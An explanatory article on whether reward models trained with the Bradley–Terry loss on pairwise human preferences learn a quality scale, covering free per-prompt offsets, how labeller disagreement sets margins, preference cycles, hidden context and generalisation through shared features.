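# Do reward models trained on pairwise comparisons learn a scale of quality or memorise their training pairs?

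## How a reward model is trained, and what a usable scale would require

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which its users treat as a measure of how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgments, then use its scores in place of human ones, because consulting people at every step of a language model's training would be too slow and expensive. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

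Human labellers usually compare responses rather than score them. A labeller sees two responses to one prompt and says which is better; the two responses and the label together make a preference pair. The labels therefore record only which response was preferred. The trained model, however, gives a number to any single response, even one to a prompt no labeller has seen, and it is not obvious what that number means.

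### Comparisons in, one number out

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. One labeller may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and the same labeller's scoring may drift over an afternoon.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that comparisons gave more accurate estimates than ratings once the noise in the comparisons was low enough. In principle, ratings carry more information, since a rating on a 100-point slider can take 100 values while a comparison yields one bit, and ratings can always be sorted into an order. But in the paper's experiments on a variety of tasks, ratings were often much noisier per judgment. The case for comparisons is therefore empirical, and it is disputed. *Beyond Ordinal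 Preferences* (2025) reports that collecting strength of preference as well as direction produced language models that people liked better. Most developers still train on direction alone. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), even when labellers mark how strongly they prefer a response, the usual practice is to reduce the mark to a winner and a loser before training.

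People sometimes disagree even when they only have to compare two responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that its labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. A training method therefore has to treat each label as fallible evidence about which response is better.

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model. At each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and a final layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace the final layer with a "linear head", which has one weight for each entry of the hidden state. The head multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the results to produce a single number. It normally uses the hidden state at the last token, which can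 depend on the whole prompt and response. The head's weights start out random, and training adjusts them along with the language model's own weights.

What connects these numbers to the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

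P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. It turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half, and large differences into probabilities near 0 or 1. The score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one is the margin, and the training loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(margin)

Training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs, which amounts to finding the scores that make people's labels most probable.

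Suppose a reward model scores three responses to one prompt at 2.0 (A), 1.0 (B) and −0.5 (C). The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a labeller will prefer the higher-scored response. That probability is 73 percent for A over B (a difference of 1.0), 82 percent for B over C (1.5) and 92 percent for A over C (2.5). If a labeller chooses A over C, the loss is 0.08. If the labeller chooses C, the loss is 2.58, about thirty times as large, and training moves the two scores closer together.

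Any two of the three probabilities determine the third, because the odds of A over B (2.7 to 1) times the odds of B over C (4.5 to 1) must equal the odds of A over C (12.2 to 1). This is a substantial assumption about people. If labellers as a group preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores could reproduce their choices.

Adding 10 to all three scores in the example changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Doubling all three scores keeps the ranking the same but changes the probabilities to 0.88, 0.95 and 0.99.

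### From robot backflips to language models

Christiano and colleagues had people compare video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They trained a network to assign a reward to each moment so that the total for each clip predicted which one a person would choose. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, given in under an hour. The researchers likened the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Because the comparisons didn't determine the rewards' zero point, they shifted and rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before using them.

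Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using about 65,000 comparisons. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues extended it to general instructions in OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Their labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs.

RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. Lambert places it beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks an answer, for example by running tests on code. Reward models remain useful where no such check exists, and they also have uses outside reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys three uses in reasoning tasks: picking among candidate answers when a user asks a question, filtering machine-written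 training data, and supplying the reward during training. All three use the same kind of score, but their requirements for it differ.

### Four questions in place of one

Whether a reward model has learned a scale or memorised its pairs is hard to answer as it stands, because "scale" covers several properties that a set of scores can have or lack separately. It divides into four questions that researchers can test:

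1. Does the model order unseen pairs correctly?
2. Do its margins give correct probabilities?
3. Do equal gaps in score mean equal gaps in quality?
4. Do scores for different prompts share a zero?

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. It does not depend on the size of the margin, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. Calibration measures whether the model's predicted probabilities are correct. Among pairs where a calibrated model gives one response a 70 percent chance of winning, that response wins 70 percent of the time. Doubling a calibrated model's scores makes it overconfident.

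An ordinal scale puts items in order, and an interval scale also makes equal differences in score stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Finishing places in a marathon form an ordinal scale, because the runner in second place may have finished a second or ten minutes behind the winner. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, because the step from 10 to 15 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 25. Its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

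Bradley–Terry scores are an interval scale in the sense that equal differences stand for equal odds of being preferred, but those odds don't measure how much better one response is than another. If two long answers to a history question are identical except that one gets a date wrong, nearly every labeller who notices the error will pick the correct answer. The margin between their scores should therefore be large, even though the correct answer is only a little better. If two very different short stories split the labellers evenly, the margin should be near zero, even if each labeller thinks one story is far superior. The margin reflects how reliably people prefer one response, which matches how much better that response is only if people's judgments are about equally noisy for every kind of pair.

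A usable scale needs a shared zero so that scores can be compared across prompts. Reward models are trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and adding a constant to the scores of all those responses doesn't change the comparisons. This constant, called a prompt offset, can therefore be large and different for every prompt. Scores can give the order of responses to one prompt and the distances between them, but they cannot show which of two responses to different prompts is better unless the offsets are known.

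### What each use needs

| Use | What the scores must provide |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt | Correct order among those answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Correct order, and meaningful relative gaps, among responses to the same prompt |
| Filtering a dataset that spans many prompts | Correct order across prompts, and so a shared zero |
| Rejecting answers below a threshold | A shared zero, and a cut-off with a fixed meaning |

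Choosing the best answer is the least demanding use, since only the top place counts. Reinforcement learning is more demanding because it raises an average. The three responses A, B and C score 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5. If the policy (the language model under training) can only either always produce B or produce A and C equally often, B scores 1.0 and the mix averages 0.75, so training favours B. If A's score were 3.0, the order would be the same, but the mix would average 1.25 and training would favour it instead. Christiano and colleagues had this problem in their robot tasks, where they could not reduce rewards to plus or minus signs, as they had in Atari, because relative magnitudes mattered to learning.

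The spread of the scores also matters, because training usually subtracts a penalty from the score when the model being trained drifts from the original language model. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the weight of that penalty. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes deep reinforcement learning as "very sensitive to the reward scale".

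Reinforcement learning, however, mostly does not need a shared zero. The policy does not choose its prompts, so adding a constant to the score of every response to one prompt does not change which responses are worth producing. Some algorithms remove the constant. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Lambert describes as particularly popular for reasoning tasks, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score and divides the result by their standard deviation. Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5 become roughly 1.14, 0.16 and −1.30, and adding 10 to each score beforehand gives the same results.

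Offsets cause problems when scores are used to filter responses. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. One can keep the best response to each prompt, or keep the five highest scores overall, which is pooled selection. Here, pooled selection keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 0.35 to all four of the fifth prompt's scores doesn't change which response is best for each prompt, but pooled selection then keeps two responses to the fifth prompt and drops the only one it had kept from the first. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) builds an evaluation around this difference, because the common benchmarks for reward models compare responses only within a prompt.

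A threshold also requires the cut-off score itself to mean something. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished model's scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. This shift adds the same constant to every score, so it does not make scores comparable between prompts. A score above zero therefore need not mean that a response beats the human reference for its own prompt.

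Calibrated probabilities matter when someone acts on the probability itself, for instance by sending pairs near 50 percent to a second labeller, but none of the four uses strictly requires them.

### What memorising a pair means

For a reward model, memorisation of a pair is usefully defined as the increase in the probability the model gives the pair's correct label when that pair is included in its training data. A rise from 0.80 to 0.83 means the model had learned nearly everything it needed from the other pairs, while a rise from 0.40 to 0.95 means it has memorised this one. Memorisation in this sense varies by degree from pair to pair, and estimating it requires training models with and without the pair.

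Under this definition, a model can memorise some pairs and still generalise well to others. Labellers disagree so often that any general rule will contradict many of the labels in preference data, and a network can fit those labels only by memorising them as exceptions. A network with billions of weights has the capacity to learn both the rule and the exceptions.

Early language experiments showed signs of both memorising pairs and learning a scale. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it fitted its training pairs at the expense of new ones. Each response appeared in several pairs, so the model trained on the same text repeatedly. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed the problem. But a model that had only memorised its pairs would do no better than chance on new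 text, and the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, trained on Reddit posts, agreed with labellers on 66.5 percent of comparisons between summaries of news articles, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9 percent).

A reward model can also generalise without having learned quality, by relying on a shortcut, which is a feature that goes with preference in the training data without being the reason for it. Stiennon and colleagues tested for one by having people make small edits that improved a summary. When the edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. A length bias like this carries over to text outside the training data, so a test for memorised pairs would not detect it.

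## What comparisons determine about a score, and what they leave open

The training loss depends on the scores only through the margins, so no amount of preference data can rule out a change to the scores that keeps every margin the same.

### A free constant for every prompt

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and let c(x) be a prompt offset, which can be any number. Adding it to the score of every response to x gives new scores r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the new margin is

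r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = [r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The offset cancels, so r and r′ have the same loss on every preference pair and the same pairwise accuracy.

Suppose one prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis and another asks for a limerick, and labellers never compare an explanation with a limerick. A reward model scores two explanations at 2.0 and 1.0 and two limericks at 0.5 and −0.5. Both margins are 1.0, so if labellers preferred the higher-scoring response in each pair, each pair has a loss of 0.313. Adding 5 to both limerick scores makes them 5.5 and 4.5 and leaves the losses unchanged, but both limericks now score above both explanations instead of below them. More comparisons within each prompt would not show which set of scores is right. If a dataset has 50,000 prompts and compares responses only within each prompt, a different constant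 can be added to the scores for each of the 50,000 prompts without changing the loss.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompts can take any value from zero to just under one without changing the loss. Training on ratings is different, because adding 5 to every limerick's score would raise a loss that penalises the squared gap between score and rating. A network trained on comparisons still outputs a particular offset for each prompt, but the loss does not determine that offset, so its size has to be measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

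Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to a mean of zero for this reason. Their case was simpler, because each network served a single task and so had one free constant rather than one per prompt. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, every clip lasted 25 steps, so a constant added to each step's reward added 25 times that constant to both clips and cancelled. The same paper also describes the scale of the rewards as arbitrary and rescales them to a standard deviation of 0.05, a value found by trial. The scale was arbitrary for the optimiser's purposes, but doubling every reward, unlike adding a constant to every reward, changes the loss, so comparisons can contain information about scale.

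### Disagreement sets the unit

That information comes from labellers choosing differently. Suppose ten labellers compare the same two responses and seven choose A. If A's score exceeds B's by m, the average loss is

−0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m)

The slope of this loss is σ(m) − 0.7. It is zero when σ(m) = 0.7, which gives m = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. A smaller margin would predict too few wins for A, and a larger one would predict too many. *Mind the Gap* (2026) derives the general result that the best-fitting difference in scores equals the logarithm of the odds of preference. Each extra unit of difference therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.72. If A won 70 of 100 comparisons, the best margin would still be about 0.85, but with less uncertainty.

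If A wins its only comparison with B, the loss keeps falling as A's margin over B grows, from 0.313 at a margin of 1 to 0.049 at 3 and 0.002 at 6. No finite margin minimises the loss, so the comparison determines that A should score higher than B but not by how much. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who wins five straight games. The best-fitting probability of victory is exactly 1, which requires an infinite gap in ability, but five games are too few to conclude that the loser can never win.

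More comparisons do not always fix this. In 1957, Lester Ford published a condition for the existence of finite best-fitting scores. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a single undefeated item breaks this condition. It also fails if two groups of items are never compared with each other.

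Preference data for language models violate this condition almost everywhere. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast these data with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from competing language models. The Arena had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so N responses have only N/2 comparisons. If every response's score were fitted separately, every margin in such a dataset would grow without limit. Asking one labeller to rank several responses doesn't help, because the top response wins all its comparisons.

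Something besides the labels must then determine the size of the margins. One of Glickman's remedies adds a small number δ of imaginary wins to each side of every pair. After a single real win, the estimated probability of another is (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ). An analyst who thinks one win should imply a 99 percent chance sets δ to 1/98, and the margin becomes 4.6. One who thinks it should imply 75 percent sets δ to 1/2, and the margin becomes 1.1. The data are the same in both cases, so the factor of four between the margins comes entirely from the analyst's prior opinion. Another remedy gives every player one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against a phantom opponent whose strength is fixed at zero. After a single real win, this gives a margin of about 1.06. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) derives much the same method from a prior distribution over the scores.

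The phantom opponent also fixes the zero point of the scale, as does the more common method of penalising the squares of the scores. Among all the shifted versions of a set of scores, the squared penalty is smallest for the one with a mean of zero. This zero point is a convention, and it can mislead. If the penalty were applied to scores fitted separately for two excellent explanations and two dreadful limericks, each pair would have a mean of zero, and the better limerick could score as high as the better explanation.

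A reward model uses the same weights to score all responses, so a larger margin on one pair may worsen the fit on a similar pair with the opposite label, which can keep margins finite. Margins also depend on how long training runs and how strongly it penalises large weights. Christiano and colleagues adjusted their weight penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, so the size of their raw rewards depended partly on that target. How far margins grow in large networks is an empirical question about overfitting.

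### Spacing depends on the assumed noise

Even with unlimited labels for every pair, turning win rates into distances requires an assumption about why people disagree. Sun and colleagues assume that each response has a fixed true utility, and that each labeller perceives that utility plus a personal bias and picks whichever response seems better. Response A beats response B when its advantage in true utility exceeds the difference in bias that favours B. The curve that converts score differences into win rates is therefore the cumulative distribution of those bias differences. A logistic distribution gives the Bradley–Terry model, and a Gaussian distribution gives the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

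Suppose A beats C in 95 percent of comparisons and B beats C in 76 percent.

| | Logistic noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between B and C (76 percent) | 1.15 | 0.71 |
| Gap between A and C (95 percent) | 2.94 | 1.64 |
| Ratio of the two gaps | 2.55 | 2.33 |
| Predicted win rate of A over B | 86 percent | 83 percent |

The two models use different units, so only the ratios are comparable. Both models put the responses in the same order, but they differ on how large A's lead over B is relative to B's lead over C. The models can be tested on the last row by asking people to compare A with B directly. Telling 86 percent from 83 percent would take roughly 500 judgments of that pair, even if the other two win rates were known exactly, and preference datasets usually have one judgment per pair.

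Developers therefore choose the logistic curve on other grounds. Sun and colleagues mention mathematical convenience and a better empirical fit in games. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, cite a more principled reason: among all models that agree on each item's average success rate, Bradley–Terry has the highest entropy, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages. Neither reason is evidence that labellers' errors are logistic. Christiano and colleagues modified the curve by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time however obvious the choice, so no predicted win rate could exceed 95 percent. Under their assumption, a 70 percent win rate implies a margin of 0.96 instead of 0.85.

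The amount of noise matters as much as its shape. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It shows that for a broad class of noise distributions, the win rate depends on the utility difference divided by the spread of the noise. A fitted margin therefore measures the utility difference relative to the spread of the labellers' noise. If two responses differ by 1 in true utility and the noise has a spread of 1, the better one wins 73 percent of the time and the fitted margin is 1. If more careful labellers compare the same two responses and their noise has half that spread, the better one wins 88 percent of the time and the fitted margin is 2.

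Comparisons determine even less about the scores when a model must also learn how noisy each one is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves this for a model that gives every response its own mean and variance. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so the scale's unit is arbitrary as well as its zero. The paper's remedy is to collect a different kind of label, which records whether a response clears a fixed threshold.

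### When scores can represent the preferences

This assumes that some set of scores reproduces people's choices. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, each with its own win rate, but their scores have only nine independent differences. For n responses, Fang and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 win rates and n − 1 free parameters. Bradley–Terry scores therefore cannot exactly reproduce most conceivable patterns of preference.

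Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data and ask when such a representation exists. Let P(x, y, y′) be the share of the dataset in which y beats y′ on prompt x. They prove that Bradley–Terry scores can represent the preferences exactly when there is a positive function h such that, for every pair that appears in the data,

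P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

Each response must have a positive number h such that the ratio of wins to losses for one response against another equals the first response's h divided by the second's. The score is the logarithm of h.

One way of collecting data guarantees this. If winners come from one distribution of responses, p₊, and losers come independently from another, p₋, then the scores

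r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

fit the preferences exactly. Suppose a response makes up 6 percent of the winners for its prompt and 2 percent of the losers. Its score is ln 3, or 1.10. Another response makes up 3 percent of the winners and 6 percent of the losers, and scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The margin is 1.79, so the model predicts that the more successful response wins 86 percent of their meetings. The data agree: that result has probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 and the reverse has probability 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006, which is six to one.

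Developers sometimes build datasets this way, taking the "good" responses from a strong language model and the "bad" ones from a weak one. The score then measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one. If the strong model uses more bullet points, bullet points will raise the score whether or not they help readers. The formula gives a score of zero to responses equally common among winners and losers, but that zero point depends on one prompt's pool of responses, and adding a constant to all of that prompt's scores would leave the loss unchanged.

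In ordinary RLHF data, a labeller picks a winner from two responses, so winners and losers are not independent. Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever Bradley–Terry scores represent the preferences, some dataset with independent winners and losers would show the same preferences. The log ratio of wins to losses gives the scores in that equivalent dataset, but not when it is computed from the raw counts. For example, if three responses have true scores of 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5 and labellers compare each pair equally often, the raw log ratios for the top two are 1.57 and 0.17. These differ by 1.40, while the true scores differ by 1.0.

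Pukdee and colleagues warn in particular about datasets in which someone makes the winner by editing the loser. Each winner then depends strongly on its own loser, which suggests that Bradley–Terry may be the wrong model. This dependence doesn't prove the model wrong, because independence is sufficient but not necessary for it to hold.

### What training recovers when no scores fit

Training produces scores even when no scores can represent the preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all compared pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true win rate and the predicted one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. If Bradley–Terry scores can represent the preferences, the best-fitting scores therefore reproduce every win rate among the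 compared pairs. If they can't, training tends toward the scores whose predictions are closest on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset.

The choice of which pairs to label can therefore change the scores even when people's preferences stay the same. Suppose A beats B 80 percent of the time, B beats C 80 percent of the time, and A beats C only 60 percent of the time. Given the first two rates, Bradley–Terry would require A to beat C 94 percent of the time. No set of scores fits all three rates, so the best-fitting margin between A and C depends on how often each pair is compared.

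| Pairs in the dataset | Fitted margin, A over C | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | 2.77 | 94 percent |
| All three pairs equally often | 1.15 | 76 percent |
| A–C nine times as often as each of the others | 0.52 | 63 percent |

All three fits have unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Swapping the logistic curve for a Gaussian one would not remove the problem. Fang and colleagues explain that every model based on score differences implies strong stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. If A beats B and B beats C 80 percent of the time, but A beats C only 60 percent of the time, the rule is broken.

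The best fit has another property that explains much of what follows. At the minimum of the loss, each response i satisfies

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ [σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − pᵢⱼ] = 0

where wᵢⱼ is how often i and j meet and pᵢⱼ is the true rate at which i beats j. The fitted scores thus give each response the correct total number of wins, but they may get the individual match-ups wrong. Any pattern of preference that leaves those totals alone has no effect on the scores.

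Pukdee and colleagues used this property in an experiment on synthetic data. They started with preferences that fitted a known set of scores, then made a second version by adding cycles in which A gained some wins over B, B gained as many over C, and C gained as many over A, so every response's total stayed the same. They trained small networks on up to 131,072 comparisons from each version. With the largest sample, the networks trained on cyclic preferences recovered the original scores about as accurately as those trained on the original preferences, with an error of 0.07 against 0.10. But their predicted win rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, against 2.8. More data could not remove the extra error in win rates, because no set of scores can represent a cycle.

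### Cycles among consistent people

Cycles can arise even when every labeller is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox. Each response wins equally often overall, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal and predict an even split for every pair. Their average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the true win rates. A developer watching the loss could easily mistake that difference for label noise.

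Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever response a majority prefers, with no assumption about margins or noise. They prove that, barring ties, scores can do this if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They also find that about 6 percent of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle. If three or more labellers draw their rankings at random from a distribution in a family that includes the uniform one, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

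A reward model could fail the theorem's test and still match the majority on nearly every pair, because a hundred responses contain 161,700 possible triples and a single cyclic one is enough to fail. Random rankings also exaggerate disagreement when some responses are plainly wrong. Another result in the same paper matters more in practice. Under similar assumptions, the probability that any one response beats all the others by majority vote tends to zero. Users of reward models care most about the top of the ranking, where there may be no majority favourite.

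Models that take two responses at once can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that assigns each response a vector instead of a number and computes a preference from the two vectors. Swapping the responses reverses the preference's sign. Such a model can express that rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. But it can't score a response on its own with a single number, which filtering and thresholds require.

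### Labellers who disagree

Most preference datasets combine many people's labels without identifying the labellers in the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from that input, such as the labeller's identity or instructions. They prove that when all pairs appear equally often and nothing restricts the scores, Bradley–Terry training orders responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. This is another case of matching total wins, here with the wins pooled across labellers who disagree.

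Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head. Suppose 60 percent of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A gets 60 percent of the vote against both B and C, so its average is 60 percent. B gets 40 percent against A but 100 percent against C, so its average is 70 percent. The fitted scores therefore put B first and predict that 42 percent of people prefer A to B, when 60 percent do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure among the known defects that reward models inherit from Borda count.

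The scores can also differ from average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and can either mention or omit the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. If 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit each because the information is a slight nuisance, while the other 20 percent gain 10 units each, mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 1.2 units. But 80 percent of comparisons favour the response that omits the grant, so the response that mentions it scores 1.39 lower.

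No algorithm could correct this from comparisons alone. If the low-income students gained 2 units instead of 10, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4 units, yet every user would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method always recovers the order of average utilities. They also show that the order learned from comparisons matches the order of average utilities when people's deviations from the average have the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. Careless errors may roughly meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example does not, because its deviations are large for one response and depend on who the user is.

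Pairwise labels can hide disagreement among labellers. If half of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent and answered at random. A dataset of anonymous pairs looks the same in both cases and gives all three responses equal scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that pairwise preferences cannot identify the types of labeller behind them, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. In this example, rankings would reveal the split because B would always come in the middle.

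Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on these labels and compared how the models scored pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The models preferred the harmful response 52.4 percent of the time when trained only on the helpfulness labels, 3.7 percent when trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 25.1 percent when trained on both. The researchers' alternative model outputs a distribution of scores for each response, which is wide where the two kinds of label conflict. Judging responses by the low end of that distribution cut the rate to 13.4 percent in their best variant, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, against 68.2 percent for the ordinary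 model. The pairs therefore contained some information about the conflict, which the ordinary model lost by giving each response a single score.

### Is there a true quality behind the comparisons?

Researchers disagree about whether the scores estimate anything beyond people's choices. Sun and colleagues assume that every response has a true utility, which labellers perceive with error. On that view, a reward model's scores estimate something real and can be more or less accurate. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true utility varies smoothly with the features of the text, a suitable network's predicted win rates approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. This recovers the utility up to a constant.

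Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that if people only ever compare responses, it is unclear whether a numerical reward means anything beyond the order it implies. They propose to judge a reward model by how often it puts two typical responses in the wrong order, which ignores the size of the scores. They prove that, by this standard, generating several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one is an optimal way to win comparisons, provided the number of responses is well chosen.

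Comparison data can settle part of this dispute, because noisy comparisons give more than a ranking. They also show how often each response beats another. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own win rate, but ten scores have only nine independent differences to reproduce them with. The win rates could therefore fail to match the scores in 36 independent ways. If the scores still fit well, that would be a substantial regularity in people's judgments and evidence that a single dimension underlies their choices.

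Pairwise comparisons do not show that equal differences in score are equal differences in quality. The Bradley–Terry model has two equivalent forms. One gives each response a score and predicts choices from the difference between scores. The other gives each response a positive strength and uses ratios, so that A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The score is the natural logarithm of the strength, so responses with scores of 0, 1 and 2 have strengths of 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Only the scores are evenly spaced, but both forms predict the same choices. Anyone who believes that responses have a true quality therefore needs a reason from outside the comparisons to equate it with the score rather than the strength.

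Sun and colleagues themselves hold that this rarely matters in practice, because a reward model that gets the order right is enough to find the best response. Order is enough for choosing among finished answers to one prompt, but in reinforcement learning the spacing between scores matters too. Sriraman and Block acknowledge the corresponding limit of their own approach: a reward model that rarely gets the order wrong can still lead to a large loss in expected reward, assuming that expected reward is meaningful at all.

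## How scores reach responses that were never compared

A chatbot leaderboard and a reward model can use the same Bradley–Terry formula, but only the reward model has to score items for which it has no comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) draw this contrast in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the published version of their 2024 paper. A new language model has no score on Chatbot Arena until people have compared it with others, but a reward model has to score responses generated after its training ended.

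### One function instead of many scores

Estimating a separate score for every response would not work. With random comparisons, estimating N scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, roughly as many as sorting N items. Leaving out constant factors, that is about 900 comparisons for 130 language models, and the Arena has far more. For 100,000 responses it is about 1.7 million, but a dataset that compares each of those responses once has only 50,000 comparisons. Even with enough comparisons, the 100,000 scores could not be used to score a new response.

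The same problem arises in sport, where analysts want to rate a team before it has played. As Sun and colleagues recount, a solution dates from 1973, when Springall made the score a weighted sum of features. For a team, the features might include its funding and the make-up of its squad. For a response y to a prompt x, the score is

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

where the φs are features and the ws are weights. Fitting the weights is then logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Every comparison carries information about the same d weights, and any response with known features has a score.

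Suppose the only features are the number of factual errors in a response and whether it answers the question directly, and training sets the weights at −0.8 per error and +0.5 for a direct answer. A new response that is direct but contains one error scores −0.3, and another that is evasive but accurate scores 0. The margin is 0.3, so the model predicts a 57 percent chance that the accurate response would be preferred, although no labeller has seen either one.

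A reward model has this form, with the entries of the hidden state as its features and the linear head as its weights. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, as in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, fitting the head to 50,000 comparisons means estimating 4,096 numbers. Fitting a separate score for each response would mean estimating 100,000.

In ordinary training, however, developers adjust the features along with the head, which means training billions more weights. A network that large can develop features that single out individual training responses, and the head can then attach a score to each, in which case the regression has memorised them. Sharing one function across all responses therefore makes generalisation possible but does not guarantee it.

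### What the convergence theorem assumes

Sun and colleagues' theorem, that a suitable network's predicted win rates approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, rests on several assumptions:

- Every response has a fixed true utility, and labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.
- The utility is a smooth function of a known and fixed embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. Two responses with nearly the same embedding therefore have nearly the same utility.
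- Comparisons in which one response is almost certain to win are rare.
- The network's weights are bounded, and only a limited number of them differ from zero.
- Training gets close to the lowest loss the network can reach.

The theorem largely rules out memorisation by assumption, because it requires the fixed embedding and the restricted network. It also guarantees accuracy only on average over new pairs from the same source as the training pairs, so it does not cover responses from a different language model.

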